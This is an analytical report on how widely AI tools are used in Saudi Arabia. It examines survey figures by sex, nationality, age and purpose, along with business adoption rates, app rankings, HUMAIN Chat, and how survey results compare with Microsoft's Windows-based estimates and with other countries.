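The worldwide gap has since narrowed or closed, at least for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) sorted users by whether their first names were typically male or female, an imperfect guide to sex. About 80% of active users had male names in the first months after the launch, but by June 2025 the share was 48%.

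A female lead in 2025 is therefore less surprising than it would have been two years earlier. But CST had already found one in 2024, when the ratio of women's use to men's was even higher, so Saudi Arabia did not simply follow the worldwide trend. The Danish study compared people in similar jobs, whereas CST compared all female and male internet users, who are very different groups in Saudi Arabia.

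### Foreign workers and the male average

In GASTAT's *Population Estimates Publication 2024* (2024), 77.2% of non-Saudi residents are male, while Saudis are split almost evenly between males and females. The table gives the numbers for ages 10 to 74, summed from GLMM's age groups.

| Ages 10–74, mid-2024 | Men and boys | Women and girls |
|---|---|---|
| Saudis | 7.47 million | 7.50 million |
| Non-Saudis | 11.61 million | 3.13 million |
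| Non-Saudi share | 60.9% | 29.4% |

The larger share of foreigners among men could create a gap in AI use even if sex made no difference. Suppose Saudi men and women use AI equally, foreign men and women also use it equally, and foreigners use it less than Saudis. The average for men would still be lower because more of them are foreigners. Statisticians call this a composition effect, a difference between groups that arises because they contain different mixes of people.

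There are good reasons to expect foreign men to use AI tools less. According to DataSaudi, 94.6% of them had jobs in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 63.9% of Saudi men, so few are likely to be students. Many foreign men do manual work, such as building or driving, which offers few occasions to use a chatbot. But the foreign workforce also includes engineers, doctors and accountants, and foreigners who don't speak Arabic well have a clear reason to use AI tools for translation.

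CST publishes no rates of AI use by nationality, so no one can test the explanation directly. For nationality alone to produce the 13.4-point gap, about 65% of Saudis and 23% of foreign residents would have to use AI tools, assuming CST's respondents mirrored the population.

The age figures make it hard to believe that AI use is 40 points lower among foreigners than among Saudis. Foreigners make up 17% of residents aged 10 to 19 and 52% of those in their twenties, so a gap that large should make AI use much lower in the older group, unless Saudis in their twenties use AI far more than Saudi teenagers do. CST found slightly higher use among people in their twenties.

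### Online shopping as a parallel

Online shopping offers a partial test because the statistics office has published shopping rates by both sex and nationality. Among Saudi internet users, 86.8% of women and 83.1% of men shopped online in 2026, a gap of only 3.7 points (GASTAT, 2026). The rate for all internet users was much lower, at 74.5%.

Foreign residents must therefore shop online much less. GASTAT's release doesn't give their rate, but it would be about 65% if the survey matched the mid-2024 population aged 15 to 74. If foreign men and women both shopped online at that rate, the overall figures would be about 80% for women and 72% for men. The gap among all residents would then be about 8 points, compared with 3.7 among Saudis.

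An older survey makes it possible to check this with published rates for both nationalities. GASTAT's *Survey of Access & Usage Households & Individuals to ICT 2021* (2021) gives these shares of internet users aged 15 and over who shopped online:

| Group | Shopped online, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Women | 58.0% |
| Men | 49.8% |
| Saudis | 62.2% |
| Non-Saudis | 40.5% |
| Everyone | 53.0% |

If Saudi internet users were split evenly by sex, nationality accounts for about two-thirds of the 8.2-point gap between women and men. The rates imply that 58% of internet users were Saudi and 39% were female, so foreigners would make up about 53% of the men and 26% of the women. Multiplying that 27-point difference by the 21.7-point difference between Saudis and foreigners gives 5.8 points, or 70% of the gap. This slightly overstates the effect of nationality, since Saudis shopped more partly because a larger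 share of them were women. Correcting for that overlap lowers the estimate to about two-thirds.

Nationality therefore explained most of the gap in online shopping, but shopping may be a poor guide to AI use. In the same survey, 89.0% of men and 75.8% of women dealt with the government online. Men were well ahead even though Saudis did this more than foreigners and a larger share of the women were Saudi.

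In the regulator's own 2020 survey, Saudis led non-Saudis in shopping by only 5.3 points, about a quarter of the difference that GASTAT found a year later. A lead that small could explain very little of CST's 15.4-point gap between women and men in 2025.

CST's other results do not support the explanation that the women it reached were keener on digital technology in general. Ajel News' *Local retailers account for 95.3% of shopping in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that, in the same edition, 86.2% of women and 85.7% of men used online banking, while men were slightly ahead on government services, at 96.2% against 95.6%.

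### Too many women in the sample

The published AI rates also reveal the share of women among the people behind CST's figures. The overall rate is an average of the female and male rates, weighted by the size of each group, so the female share is

(45.2 − 39.4) ÷ (52.8 − 39.4) = 43.3%

Because the published rates are rounded, women's implied share of the sample could be between 42.5% and 44%, and the 2025 shopping rates give nearly the same answer. But women and girls make up 35.8% of residents aged 10 to 74. Internet access cannot explain the difference, since almost everyone is online. CST seems to have included about a fifth more women than a representative sample would contain. GASTAT uses weights to correct for such imbalances, but CST seems not to have done so.

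Correcting the share of women while keeping each sex's rate of AI use unchanged would alter the headline figure only slightly. AI use would be 44.2% in 2025 instead of 45.2%, and 20.8% in 2024 instead of 21.5%. The rise would be 23.4 points instead of the published 23.7.

The mismatch matters more because it may mean that the survey reached too few foreign men. If the sex ratio within each nationality matched the population's, about 76% of CST's respondents would have to be Saudi for 43.3% of the total to be female. Saudis are only about 50% of the population in this age range. The regulator's 2020 telephone survey similarly overrepresented Saudis. Labourers who work long hours and live in shared housing may be hard to reach. Another possible explanation is that women of all nationalities were more willing to answer.

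If 76% of the respondents were Saudi, nationality can explain less of the gap between men and women than the population figures suggest. Foreigners would make up about 33% of the men in the survey and 12% of the women, a difference of 21 points instead of the 31 in the population. Even if no foreign residents used AI, the gap in use would be only about 12.6 points, so nationality alone could not account for the reported gap of 13.4 points.

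The mix of nationalities realistically contributes much less. If foreigners were 20 points behind Saudis in AI use, roughly as GASTAT found for shopping, the mix would add about 4 points to the gap in such a sample, or 6 points in one that mirrored the population. If they were only 5 points behind, as in the regulator's 2020 shopping figures, the mix would add between 1 and 2 points. These estimates are guesses by analogy with shopping, but all are less than half of the gap.

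A shortage of foreign men in the sample could also make the published gap too small. If the missing men use AI less than the men CST reached, the true male rate is below 39.4%.

### Age, study and jobs

Age explains almost none of the gap between women and men. Girls and women in the kingdom are younger on average, and 23% of those aged 10 to 74 are under 20, compared with 13% of men and boys. But if both sexes used AI at the national rate for their age, 45.5% of women and 44.9% of men would use it, a gap of 0.6 points.

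Study seems to be a more important reason for the gap. Among people who use AI tools, 42.4% of women and 32.9% of men use them for study or education, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates gives about 22.4% of all female internet users and 13.0% of male ones who use AI for study, a gap of 9.4 points. Those who use AI only for other purposes make up 30.4% of female internet users and 26.4% of male ones, a gap of 4 points.

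Study accounts for most of the difference in this calculation, 9.4 of the 13.4 points, but that doesn't mean it causes all of that amount. Many students would use a chatbot even without coursework, and the category may include teachers and parents who help with homework. The calculation also overlaps with the composition argument, because the millions of foreign working men lower the share of men who are students.

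Girls may also be more involved in school activities that encourage the use of digital tools. In its October 2026 news, GASTAT reported that about 1.2 million girls and 620,000 boys entered a statistics competition it runs with the education ministry. This is weak evidence, because the competition was not about AI and the numbers may only reflect how schools organised the entries.

Differences in schooling among adults could also explain part of the gap, especially if many of the foreign men in manual jobs left school early. CST has not published AI use by education, and its figures cannot separate the effect of schooling from that of nationality or occupation.

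Employment alone would suggest higher AI use among men, since they are much more likely to have a job in which AI could be useful. DataSaudi reports employment rates of 33.7% for Saudi women and 34.7% for foreign women. Even if every employed woman used AI tools, women and girls without jobs would still have to account for about 19 of the 52.8 percentage points. This comparison is rough because CST also counts children. The type of job could still lower men's use, since desk jobs give more reason to use a chatbot than construction work does.

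CST could largely settle the question by publishing AI use by sex within each age group. Foreigners make up 17% of boys and 16% of girls aged 10 to 19, but 73% of men and 41% of women in their thirties. So if foreign workers are the main reason for the gap, it should nearly disappear among teenagers and be wide among people in their thirties. If girls use AI more for schoolwork, there should be a clear gap among teenagers too.

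## What do people use AI tools for, and how much of it is work?

In 2025, 80.8% of people who used AI tools in Saudi Arabia said they used them to find information, and only 17.3% said they used them for work-related tasks. People who use AI for work therefore make up about 7.8% of all internet users in the country. The real share is probably higher, because the regulator listed writing, translation and programming as separate uses, and people do all three at work.

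The first column of figures below comes from Okaz. The second multiplies each share by 45.2%, the overall rate that CST reported.

| Use | Share of AI users, 2025 | Share of all internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 80.8% | 36.5% |
| Generating ideas | 40.1% | 18.1% |
| Study and education | 37.7% | 17.0% |
| Making images, videos or presentations | 25.7% | 11.6% |
| Translation | 25.1% | 11.3% |
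| Work-related tasks | 17.3% | 7.8% |
| Writing | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| Programming and technical tasks | 13.5% | 6.1% |

Respondents could name more than one use. The eight shares add up to 254.5%, so the average AI user named about two and a half uses. Like the overall rate, the shares measure how many people use AI for each purpose, not how much they use it.

CST's 2024 edition gave no breakdown of uses, so its figures don't show whether people who started using AI tools in 2025 use them for different purposes than earlier users do. But the share of internet users who use AI to find information must have risen by at least 15 percentage points, since 36.5% did so in 2025 and only 21.5% had used AI tools for any purpose the year before.

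### Differences between women and men

Women are more likely than men to use AI tools at all, and those who do are also more likely to use them for certain things. The gap is widest for study, as the previous section described. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives these shares of AI users:

| Use | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and education | 42.4% | 32.9% | 9.5 |
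| Making images, videos or presentations | 29.7% | 21.6% | 8.1 |
| Translation | 26.8% | 23.4% | 3.4 |
| Programming and technical tasks | 14.3% | 12.8% | 1.5 |

For finding information, generating ideas and writing, men were ahead by less than one point.

The gaps between men and women for translation and programming could be due to chance. If the regulator surveyed 5,000 internet users, about 2,260 of them used AI tools, and the margin of error on the gap would be about ±3.6 points for translation and ±2.8 for programming. The gaps for study and images are too large to be due to chance, at least in a simple random sample.

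The published split covers every use except work-related tasks. Men might well be ahead there, since far more of them have jobs.

Women are overrepresented in the sample, but correcting for this would lower the overall shares for study and for images by less than one percentage point each.

### Why the share for work is probably too low

If CST's respondents are representative of the population, the 17.3% corresponds to about 2.3 million people. Many internet users have no job, so the rate among workers must be higher than 7.8%. Employment rates on DataSaudi imply that roughly 60% of residents aged 10 to 74 work, which would mean that about 13% of workers named work-related tasks as a use of AI.

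The list of uses mixes settings, such as "work" and "study", with tasks, such as "translation" and "writing". An accountant who has ChatGPT translate a supplier's email could choose translation, work or both. The 17.3% figure for work therefore leaves out people who use a chatbot for their job but chose only the task, such as translation or finding information.

The effect could be large. As an invented example, suppose a third of the answers for translation, writing and programming came from people who did these things for their job but did not also choose "work", and that each of these answers came from a different person. About 35% of AI users would then use the tools for work, or 16% of all internet users, twice the published figure.

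The 13.5% who named programming and technical tasks correspond to about 1.8 million people. That is surely far more than the number of professional programmers in the kingdom, so the category must include many students, hobbyists, and people who asked a chatbot how to fix a phone.

BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*, a repost of figures from the European Union's statistics office, Eurostat, reports that 15.1% of people aged 16 to 74 used these tools for work, 25.1% for personal purposes and 9.4% for formal education. About 46% of the EU's users therefore used them for work, compared with 17.3% in Saudi Arabia.

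Users aged 10 to 19 explain only a little of this difference. They make up about a fifth of AI users in Saudi Arabia, and even if none of them used AI for work, the share of older users who did would be only about 22%. The rest may come partly from how the regulator grouped the answers and partly from real differences in jobs, since many of the kingdom's workers do manual jobs.

### Which AI apps people download

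ChatGPT was the most downloaded AI app in Saudi Arabia in 2025, followed by Google Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Microsoft Copilot, according to Middle East AI News. The app from the Saudi company HUMAIN came tenth.

ChatGPT and Gemini also held the first two places in 2024, and Copilot was already in the top ten. DeepSeek, Grok and HUMAIN are new to the top ten, so at least three of the earlier apps must have dropped out. The CST list for 2024 included several apps with generic names, such as Chatbot AI, ChatOn AI and Chat & Ask AI, whose makers mostly sell access to other companies' models. In 2025, the top five all came from companies that develop their own models. People may have become better at telling these companies' apps from the resellers' apps, or the developers' apps may have become easier to get.

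Downloads are a poor measure of use because someone who opens ChatGPT every day for years and someone who tries a new chatbot once each count as one download. An app with five million regular users that gains 100,000 more will have fewer new downloads than a new app that 500,000 people try once.

Download counts also miss everyone who uses a chatbot through a website, which matters because 47.4% of internet users in the kingdom go online with a computer. They miss AI features inside apps people already have, such as WhatsApp. A ranking gives only the order, so the first app could have twice or a hundred times as many downloads as the tenth.

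SensorTower, which CST lists among its sources, gives hours of use separately from downloads in its yearly report on mobile apps, which *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* summarises. A ranking of AI apps in Saudi Arabia by hours could look quite different from the one by downloads.

### HUMAIN and its chat app

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched the AI company HUMAIN in May 2025. HUMAIN builds data centres, AI models, and products for consumers and businesses. By September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public but had not set a date or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

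The company released its chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, on 25 August 2025, at first only in Saudi Arabia. The app can search the web, take spoken questions in several Arabic dialects and switch between Arabic and English within a conversation. In its announcement, HUMAIN (2025) called on "every citizen" to use and test it.

At launch, the app ran on ALLAM 34B, a large language model that HUMAIN designed mainly for Arabic. The "34B" stands for 34 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body, developed the earlier ALLAM models. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that HUMAIN took over the project in May 2025 and trained the 34B version from scratch.

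In the headline of its announcement, the company calls ALLAM 34B the world's most advanced "Arabic-first" model. In the text, it claims only that the AI company Cohere had verified it as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world. The second claim doesn't cover models from American and Chinese companies, many of which also handle Arabic.

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested the model through the chat app and gave it 4.74 out of 5 for handling Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, 4.64 for reasoning, and 4.21, its lowest score, for keeping to a dialect. These scores are good, but they do not show how the model compares with ChatGPT or Gemini, the apps that most people in the kingdom download.

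HUMAIN has since announced a much larger Arabic model, humain-m3, with 428 billion parameters. GDN Online reports that HUMAIN commissioned the model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and offers it as a research preview to developers, researchers and businesses on a separate platform.

HUMAIN Chat's tenth place is respectable if the ranking covers all of 2025, because the app was available for only about four months of that year. But launches tend to bring a burst of downloads, especially when a state-owned company promotes the app as a national achievement. The ranking does not show how many people were still using the app at the end of the year.

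### How many businesses use AI?

In the statistics office's survey of businesses, 33.1% of establishments used AI in 2025, up from the 27.6% that Arab News' *Saudi businesses step up AI use as adoption reaches 27.6%* (2025) reported for 2024. The growth of "20 percent" described in the press is the relative increase, equivalent to a rise of 5.5 percentage points.

The table shows the five leading sectors for 2025 listed in Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026), with their 2024 rates.

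| Sector | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 52.8% | 61.1% | 8.3 |
| Finance and insurance | 44.7% | 52.9% | 8.2 |
| Education | 42.1% | 51% | 8.9 |
| Transport and storage | 38.3% | 44.4% | 6.1 |
| Professional activities | 39.2% | 43.9% | 4.7 |
| All establishments | 27.6% | 33.1% | 5.5 |

Sectors with more manual work were well behind in 2024, with rates of 25.8% in construction, 26% in manufacturing and 25% in wholesale and retail trade. The survey's wide definition of AI is a likely reason these rates weren't lower, since it would be surprising if a quarter of construction firms had built chatbots into their work by then.

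GASTAT's *Methodology and Quality Report for ICT Access and Usage Statistics for Establishments* (2026) describes the method for the survey's 2024 round. The office grouped the establishments in its business register by economic activity, region and size, then drew a sample of 47,893. The sample included every establishment with 50 or more employees and a random selection of the smaller ones. Interviewers collected the answers by telephone or in person over 52 days. The office then weighted the results, as it does in its household survey.

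With a sample that large, chance matters little. The margin of error on the 27.6% would be about ±0.4 points if everyone had answered and the sample were a simple random one, or about ±0.7 with a design effect of 3. It seems that not everyone answered, since 246 staff averaging three interviews a day each could have completed about 38,000 in 52 days. Even 38,000 interviews would be ample, and if the 2025 round was of similar size, sampling error would not explain the rise of 5.5 points.

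The AI rate is a share of the establishments that use the internet. These make up 98% of all establishments, so the rate would be almost the same if it included the rest.

### What counts as AI use in a business

GASTAT's questionnaire for the *Survey of ICT Access and Use by Establishments 2024* defines AI far more broadly than most people would. Its examples include chatbots and machine translation, but also face recognition, data analysis based on machine learning, warehouse robots and self-flying drones.

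Interviewers then ask whether the establishment used AI during the year for each of seven purposes:

- marketing or sales
- production or services
- administration and management
- logistics
- the security of its computer systems
- accounting and finance
- research and development

A firm presumably counts as an AI user if it answers "yes" just once. It could therefore qualify by using face recognition for computer logins, or security software that detects attacks with machine learning, even if nobody there has ever opened ChatGPT.

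The survey can also miss AI use, because one person answers for the whole establishment and may not know that a colleague drafts letters with a chatbot on a personal phone.

As with CST's figures, some of the 5.5-point rise could come from a change in what people call AI. For the 2024 round, GASTAT relied on 2022 tests of the questionnaire, from the year ChatGPT came out. A manager who saw antivirus programs as ordinary software then might call them AI now.

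### Why the rates for people and businesses do not compare

Usage rates of 45.2% among internet users and 33.1% among establishments do not show that people are ahead of companies in using AI, because the two surveys measured different things. The regulator asked people about AI tools, which most of them probably took to mean chatbots, and counted use for any purpose. The statistics office asked about many kinds of AI, but only about their use for business.

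Another difference is that the business survey counts establishments instead of people, so its rate can be much lower or higher than the share of workers who use AI. For example, suppose ten firms have 1,000 workers in total, with 910 at one firm and 10 at each of the other nine. If only the large firm uses AI, the business rate is 10%, but up to 91% of the workers could be using it. If only three of the small firms use AI, the business rate is 30%, but those firms employ only 3% of the workers.

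The growth rates are also hard to compare. AI use rose by 23.7 percentage points among internet users and by 5.5 points among establishments, but the business survey includes older technologies, such as fraud detection in banks, that many firms had adopted long before chatbots became popular. So chatbot use in firms may have grown much faster than their overall AI use.

For the same reasons, the 51% rate in education does not measure how many teachers or pupils use AI. A private school that uses AI only to process invoices would count toward the rate.

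### What surveys of workers found

Surveys that ask workers directly give much higher rates than the 13% implied by CST's figures. The *Middle East Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025*, by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, found that 69% of employees in Saudi Arabia had used AI in their job in the past 12 months, compared with 54% worldwide. In Saudi Arabia, 36% used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) weekly or daily.

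The 69% cannot hold for all workers in the kingdom if CST's overall rate is right. About 60% of residents work, so it would mean that 41% of all residents use AI in their jobs. Teenagers who use AI, few of whom have jobs, make up about another 9%. These two groups alone would exceed the 45.2% who use AI tools for any purpose.

PwC probably reached mostly office workers, or its respondents counted kinds of AI that CST's did not. Its sample was also small, with 1,286 respondents across the whole Middle East, only some of them in Saudi Arabia (PwC, 2025). The same release puts the rate of AI use at work at 75% for the region, while the Saudi findings put it at 70%.

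A Deloitte survey of 1,000 consumers in Saudi Arabia aged 18 to 50 gives another reason to doubt PwC's 69% rate for AI use at work. In the survey, 66% used AI tools for any purpose in 2026, up from 49% a year earlier. Both rates are lower than PwC's, even though they include use outside work.

The figure of 36% using generative AI at least weekly is easier to reconcile with the regulator's survey. If it held for all workers, these weekly users would make up about 22% of residents, nearly three times the 7.8% who named work-related tasks. The survey's separate categories for translation, writing and other tasks could explain the difference. The true share of workers who use AI tools in their jobs is therefore likely to be well above 13% and well below 69%.

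The consultancy BCG reports even higher rates for the Gulf. In its 2026 survey, 95% of managers and leaders used AI, and the rate among frontline employees was above the worldwide average of 74%, according to People Matters. These results combine Saudi Arabia with the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Qatar, so they don't show the rate for Saudi Arabia alone.

There is even less evidence on what AI does for Saudi workers. Workers in the BCG survey reported significant productivity gains, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Someone who uses AI to draft a report in half the time may overlook the time they later spend correcting mistakes. A better test would compare the output of similar employees with and without the tools.

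## How does Saudi Arabia compare with other countries, and why do other measures differ?

Microsoft estimates that 26.2% of people aged 15 to 64 in Saudi Arabia used generative AI in the second half of 2025, far below CST's figure of 45.2% of internet users for the year. In Microsoft's series, Saudi Arabia is well above the world average, close to the United States, and far behind the United Arab Emirates. Differences in age range and internet access explain almost none of the gap between the two Saudi figures. Phone use, CST's mix of respondents and the wording of its question could explain the rest, but no one has published the data needed to separate their effects.

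### Microsoft's figures for Saudi Arabia

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts the Saudi share at 23.7% for the first half of 2025 and 26.2% for the second. The increase of 2.5 percentage points was among the ten largest in the world, but the share was far from doubling. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the same two figures and adds 29.4% for the first quarter of 2026.

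The second-quarter figures came out on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported a figure of 31.4% for Saudi Arabia in *UAE leads the world in generative AI use at 73.3%* (2026). The last column of estimates below comes from Al Bayan, and the others from Microsoft.

| Share of people aged 15–64 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Total rise in points |
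|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 13.9 |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 8.7 |
| Qatar | 35.7% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 43.5% | 7.8 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 14.7 |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% | 5.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7% | 26.2% | 29.4% | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 3.7 |

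The Saudi share rose by about a third over this period, while the global share rose by about a quarter. Saudi Arabia moved a little closer to the United States and stayed 12 points behind Qatar. The gap with the UAE widened from 36 points to 42.

Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th place to 25th in the second quarter of 2026, the biggest climb of any country, according to *Microsoft reveals global Gen AI use still rising* (2026) from the Thai news site RYT9. In the first quarter, only 0.8 points had separated Saudi Arabia from Italy in 25th place, so a gain of 2 points was enough to pass several countries.

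Two other Gulf states, Oman (26.5%) and Kuwait (21.1%), were below Saudi Arabia in the first quarter. Jordan, at 29.7%, was slightly above it, but Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan in the second quarter.

AI use is generally higher in richer countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's series, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per person. Most high-income countries had shares between 25% and 45%, so Saudi Arabia's 23.7% was just below the usual range. Income is only a rough guide to AI use, though. Kuwait's income per person is slightly higher than Saudi Arabia's, and Jordan's is about a seventh of Saudi Arabia's.

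Microsoft attributes the UAE's lead to early government planning, including appointing a minister for AI in 2017, and to public trust in AI. In a 2025 survey, trust was about 67% in the UAE and 32% in the United States. This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft does not test it against others. Using AI may also increase trust, since people who find a chatbot helpful have more reason to trust it.

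### From Windows data to a national share

Microsoft cannot count everyone who uses a chatbot. It observes some people on Windows devices and estimates the rest, in these steps:

1. Microsoft takes data from Windows computers and tablets whose users share it, and checks who visited any of 19 AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek.
2. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, because they may do most of their browsing elsewhere.
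3. In countries where unusually few people share their data, it moves the result towards the world average.
4. It multiplies the result by a factor for how common computers and tablets are in the country.
5. It adds phone users, based on how much of the country's web traffic comes from phones.
6. It subtracts an estimate of the people who use AI on both kinds of device, so as not to count them twice.

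The 90-minute rule applies to all activity, not to time spent with AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that a single visit to one of the 19 tools is enough to count as a user. Microsoft's Saudi figure is therefore not low because it leaves out occasional users. (MediaPost described the series as showing how many people use AI daily, which is wrong for the same reason.)

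The third step is a weighted average of the country's own result and the world average. If people in a country share their data at half the world's average rate, each gets half the weight, so an observed share of 40% and a world average of 20% would give 30%. Countries with an above-average sharing rate keep their own result. Misra and colleagues do not give Saudi Arabia's data-sharing rate, so it is unclear whether this step lowered the Saudi figure.

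For the fourth step, Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to estimate the number of all computers and tablets. It then divides by the population aged 15 to 64. Because some countries have more devices than people, it converts the ratios to a scale:

factor = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th percentile − lowest ratio) + 0.1

The 90th percentile is the ratio that only a tenth of countries exceed. A country at that ratio gets a factor of 1, the country with the lowest ratio gets 0.1, and a country halfway between them gets 0.55. The factor therefore shows a country's position relative to others, not the share of its people who have a computer. The Saudi factor could fall if people in other countries bought more computers, even if nothing changed in Saudi Arabia.

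The last two steps are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the first four steps give 10% for AI use on computers and tablets, and phones produce 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers. Microsoft would then assume that 15% use AI on a phone. If phone and computer use were unrelated, 1.5% of people (10% of 15%) would do both, which gives a total of

10% + 15% − 1.5% = 23.5%

These inputs are invented, although the total happens to be close to the Saudi figure. People who use ChatGPT on a laptop are probably more likely to use it on a phone too, which Misra and colleagues acknowledge would make their estimates slightly too high. In the example, the total would be only 15% if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone.

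Microsoft's reports also mention an adjustment for internet access. In the technical paper, internet access affects only a second set of figures, which give AI use as a share of people online. Both figures are 23.7% for Saudi Arabia because practically everyone there is online.

### Why phones are a problem for the Saudi estimate

Nearly everyone in Saudi Arabia goes online by phone, but CST found that only 47.4% of internet users went online with a computer in 2025 and 39.2% with a tablet. Microsoft therefore has little or no direct data on what a large part of the population does online, and has to infer it from web traffic.

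Web traffic is a poor substitute for a count of people. Someone who owns a phone and a computer but browses mostly on the phone adds to phone traffic without being an additional user. The method also assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split the rest of their internet use. The phone share of AI use could be higher or lower than that, because long documents are easier to handle on a computer, while a quick question or a photo of a homework problem suits a phone.

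Microsoft also limits the phone adjustment. If a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. This prevents a few extreme ratios from producing implausible results, but it could also remove a real difference in a country that relies heavily on phones. The technical paper does not list the countries affected.

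Only a large error in the phone adjustment could explain the whole gap. In the example above, raising the total from 23.5% to 45% would require about 39% of people to use AI on a phone, instead of 15%. The phone factor would have to be 3.9 instead of 1.5.

The list of 19 tools causes a smaller problem. It does not include HUMAIN Chat or Poe, so people who use only those apps would not count, though most users of those apps have probably tried ChatGPT too. AI features in search engines and messaging apps matter more. Some of CST's respondents may have counted them, but using them would not count as a visit to a listed site.

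Misra and colleagues accept that their measure is biased towards computers and the kind of people who use Microsoft products. They suggest adding data from companies that track mobile apps, such as SensorTower. CST lists SensorTower as a source for its own report, so these data may already exist for Saudi Arabia.

The dates are also inexact. Microsoft labels the 23.7% as covering the first half of 2025, but the same number appears in the technical paper, where the data go back to late 2024. Averaging over a long period can hide rapid growth. Misra and colleagues found that China's share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, yet the table in the same paper gives China 15.4%. A similar jump in Saudi Arabia would be hard to see in the published figures, though the 26.2% for the following half-year makes a doubling unlikely unless use then fell.

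### Surveys in other countries

Surveys avoid the phone problem because people can report what they do on any device. But surveys differ in their respondents and questions, as shown in the table, which also includes Microsoft's estimate for comparison.

| Source | Population | Ages | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | Internet users in Saudi Arabia | 10–74, apparently | AI tools | 2025 | 45.2% |
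| Deloitte | Consumers in Saudi Arabia | 18–50 | AI tools | 2025 | 49% |
| Deloitte | Consumers in Saudi Arabia | 18–50 | AI tools | 2026 | 66% |
| Deloitte | Consumers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | 18–50 | AI tools | 2025 | 58% |
| Eurostat | People in the EU | 16–74 | Generative AI tools | 2025 | 32.7% |
| NSO Malta | Internet users in Malta | 16–24 | Generative AI tools | 2025 | 76.4% |
| NSO Malta | Internet users in Malta | 65–74 | Generative AI tools | 2025 | 12.5% |
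| Microsoft | People in Saudi Arabia | 15–64 | A visit to one of 19 tools | Second half of 2025 | 26.2% |

Deloitte's 49% for Saudi Arabia is close to CST's average of about 47% for people of similar age, those in their twenties, thirties and forties. With 1,000 respondents, Deloitte's margin of error is about ±3 points, so the gap of about 2 points could be due to sampling alone.

This agreement is the best outside support for CST's 2025 figure, but it is not conclusive. Both surveys could have the same bias if people who like technology are more willing to take part. Deloitte also surveyed "consumers", who may include few of the labourers who make up much of the kingdom's foreign workforce.

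Deloitte surveyed 2,000 people in Saudi Arabia and the UAE and found a combined rate of 58%. If half of them lived in each country and the 49% figure came from the Saudi half, the UAE's rate was about 67%. That is fairly close to Microsoft's 59.4% and 64.0% for the UAE in 2025, but Deloitte's rate for Saudi Arabia is about twice Microsoft's. The UAE's lead therefore shrinks from more than 35 points in Microsoft's series to about 18 in Deloitte's. Microsoft's Windows data may miss a larger share of users in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, perhaps because fewer people in Saudi Arabia use a computer.

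### Is Saudi Arabia ahead of the European Union?

CST's figure for Saudi Arabia is 12.5 points higher than Eurostat's figure for the EU. In Microsoft's series, however, Saudi Arabia was about 6 points behind the EU. Microsoft's tables cover 22 of the 27 EU members, and their population-weighted average is about 30% for the first half of 2025 and 32% for the second.

Age explains most of Saudi Arabia's lead in the surveys. About a quarter of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU are 60 or older, and in every country with figures by age, older people use AI much less. If the EU's population used AI at the Saudi rate for each age group, its overall rate would be about 35%, only slightly above Eurostat's 32.7%. Foreign workers produce a similar composition effect in the Saudi figures for men and women.

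The remaining 2 points could easily come from differences in who is counted. Eurostat's figure is a share of all people, including those who are offline. Microsoft puts internet access in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, at 90.1%. If the EU had the same rate, Eurostat's figure would equal about 36% of internet users, and Saudi Arabia would no longer be ahead.

Young people in Saudi Arabia do not seem unusually likely to use AI. People in their twenties have the highest rate of any Saudi age group, but it is about 20 percentage points lower than the rate among internet users aged 16 to 24 in Malta, and well below the rate for that age group in Latvia.

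Microsoft's average of 30% to 32% for the EU is very close to Eurostat's 32.7%, so estimates from Windows data are not always half the survey result. But errors for individual countries can cancel out in an average. Misra and colleagues found that AI use in Denmark and the United States was lower than their incomes would predict, and suggested public attitudes, education and regulation as possible reasons. Another possible reason is that Microsoft's estimates for those countries are too low.

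### Did Saudi Arabia's 21.5% beat the world average?

Saudi Arabia's rate of 21.5% was probably not comparable with the world average of 15% cited in some press coverage in 2025, which reported that the Saudi rate was higher. CST's figure is a share of internet users, whereas world averages of about 15%, such as Microsoft's 15.1% for the first half of 2025, are usually shares of a whole population, including people who cannot go online.

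Measuring AI use among internet users instead of the whole population makes little difference in Saudi Arabia, but it raises the global figure because about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. If 15% of all people use AI, and all of them are online, then about 22% of internet users do. Saudi Arabia's 21.5% would be roughly average on that basis.

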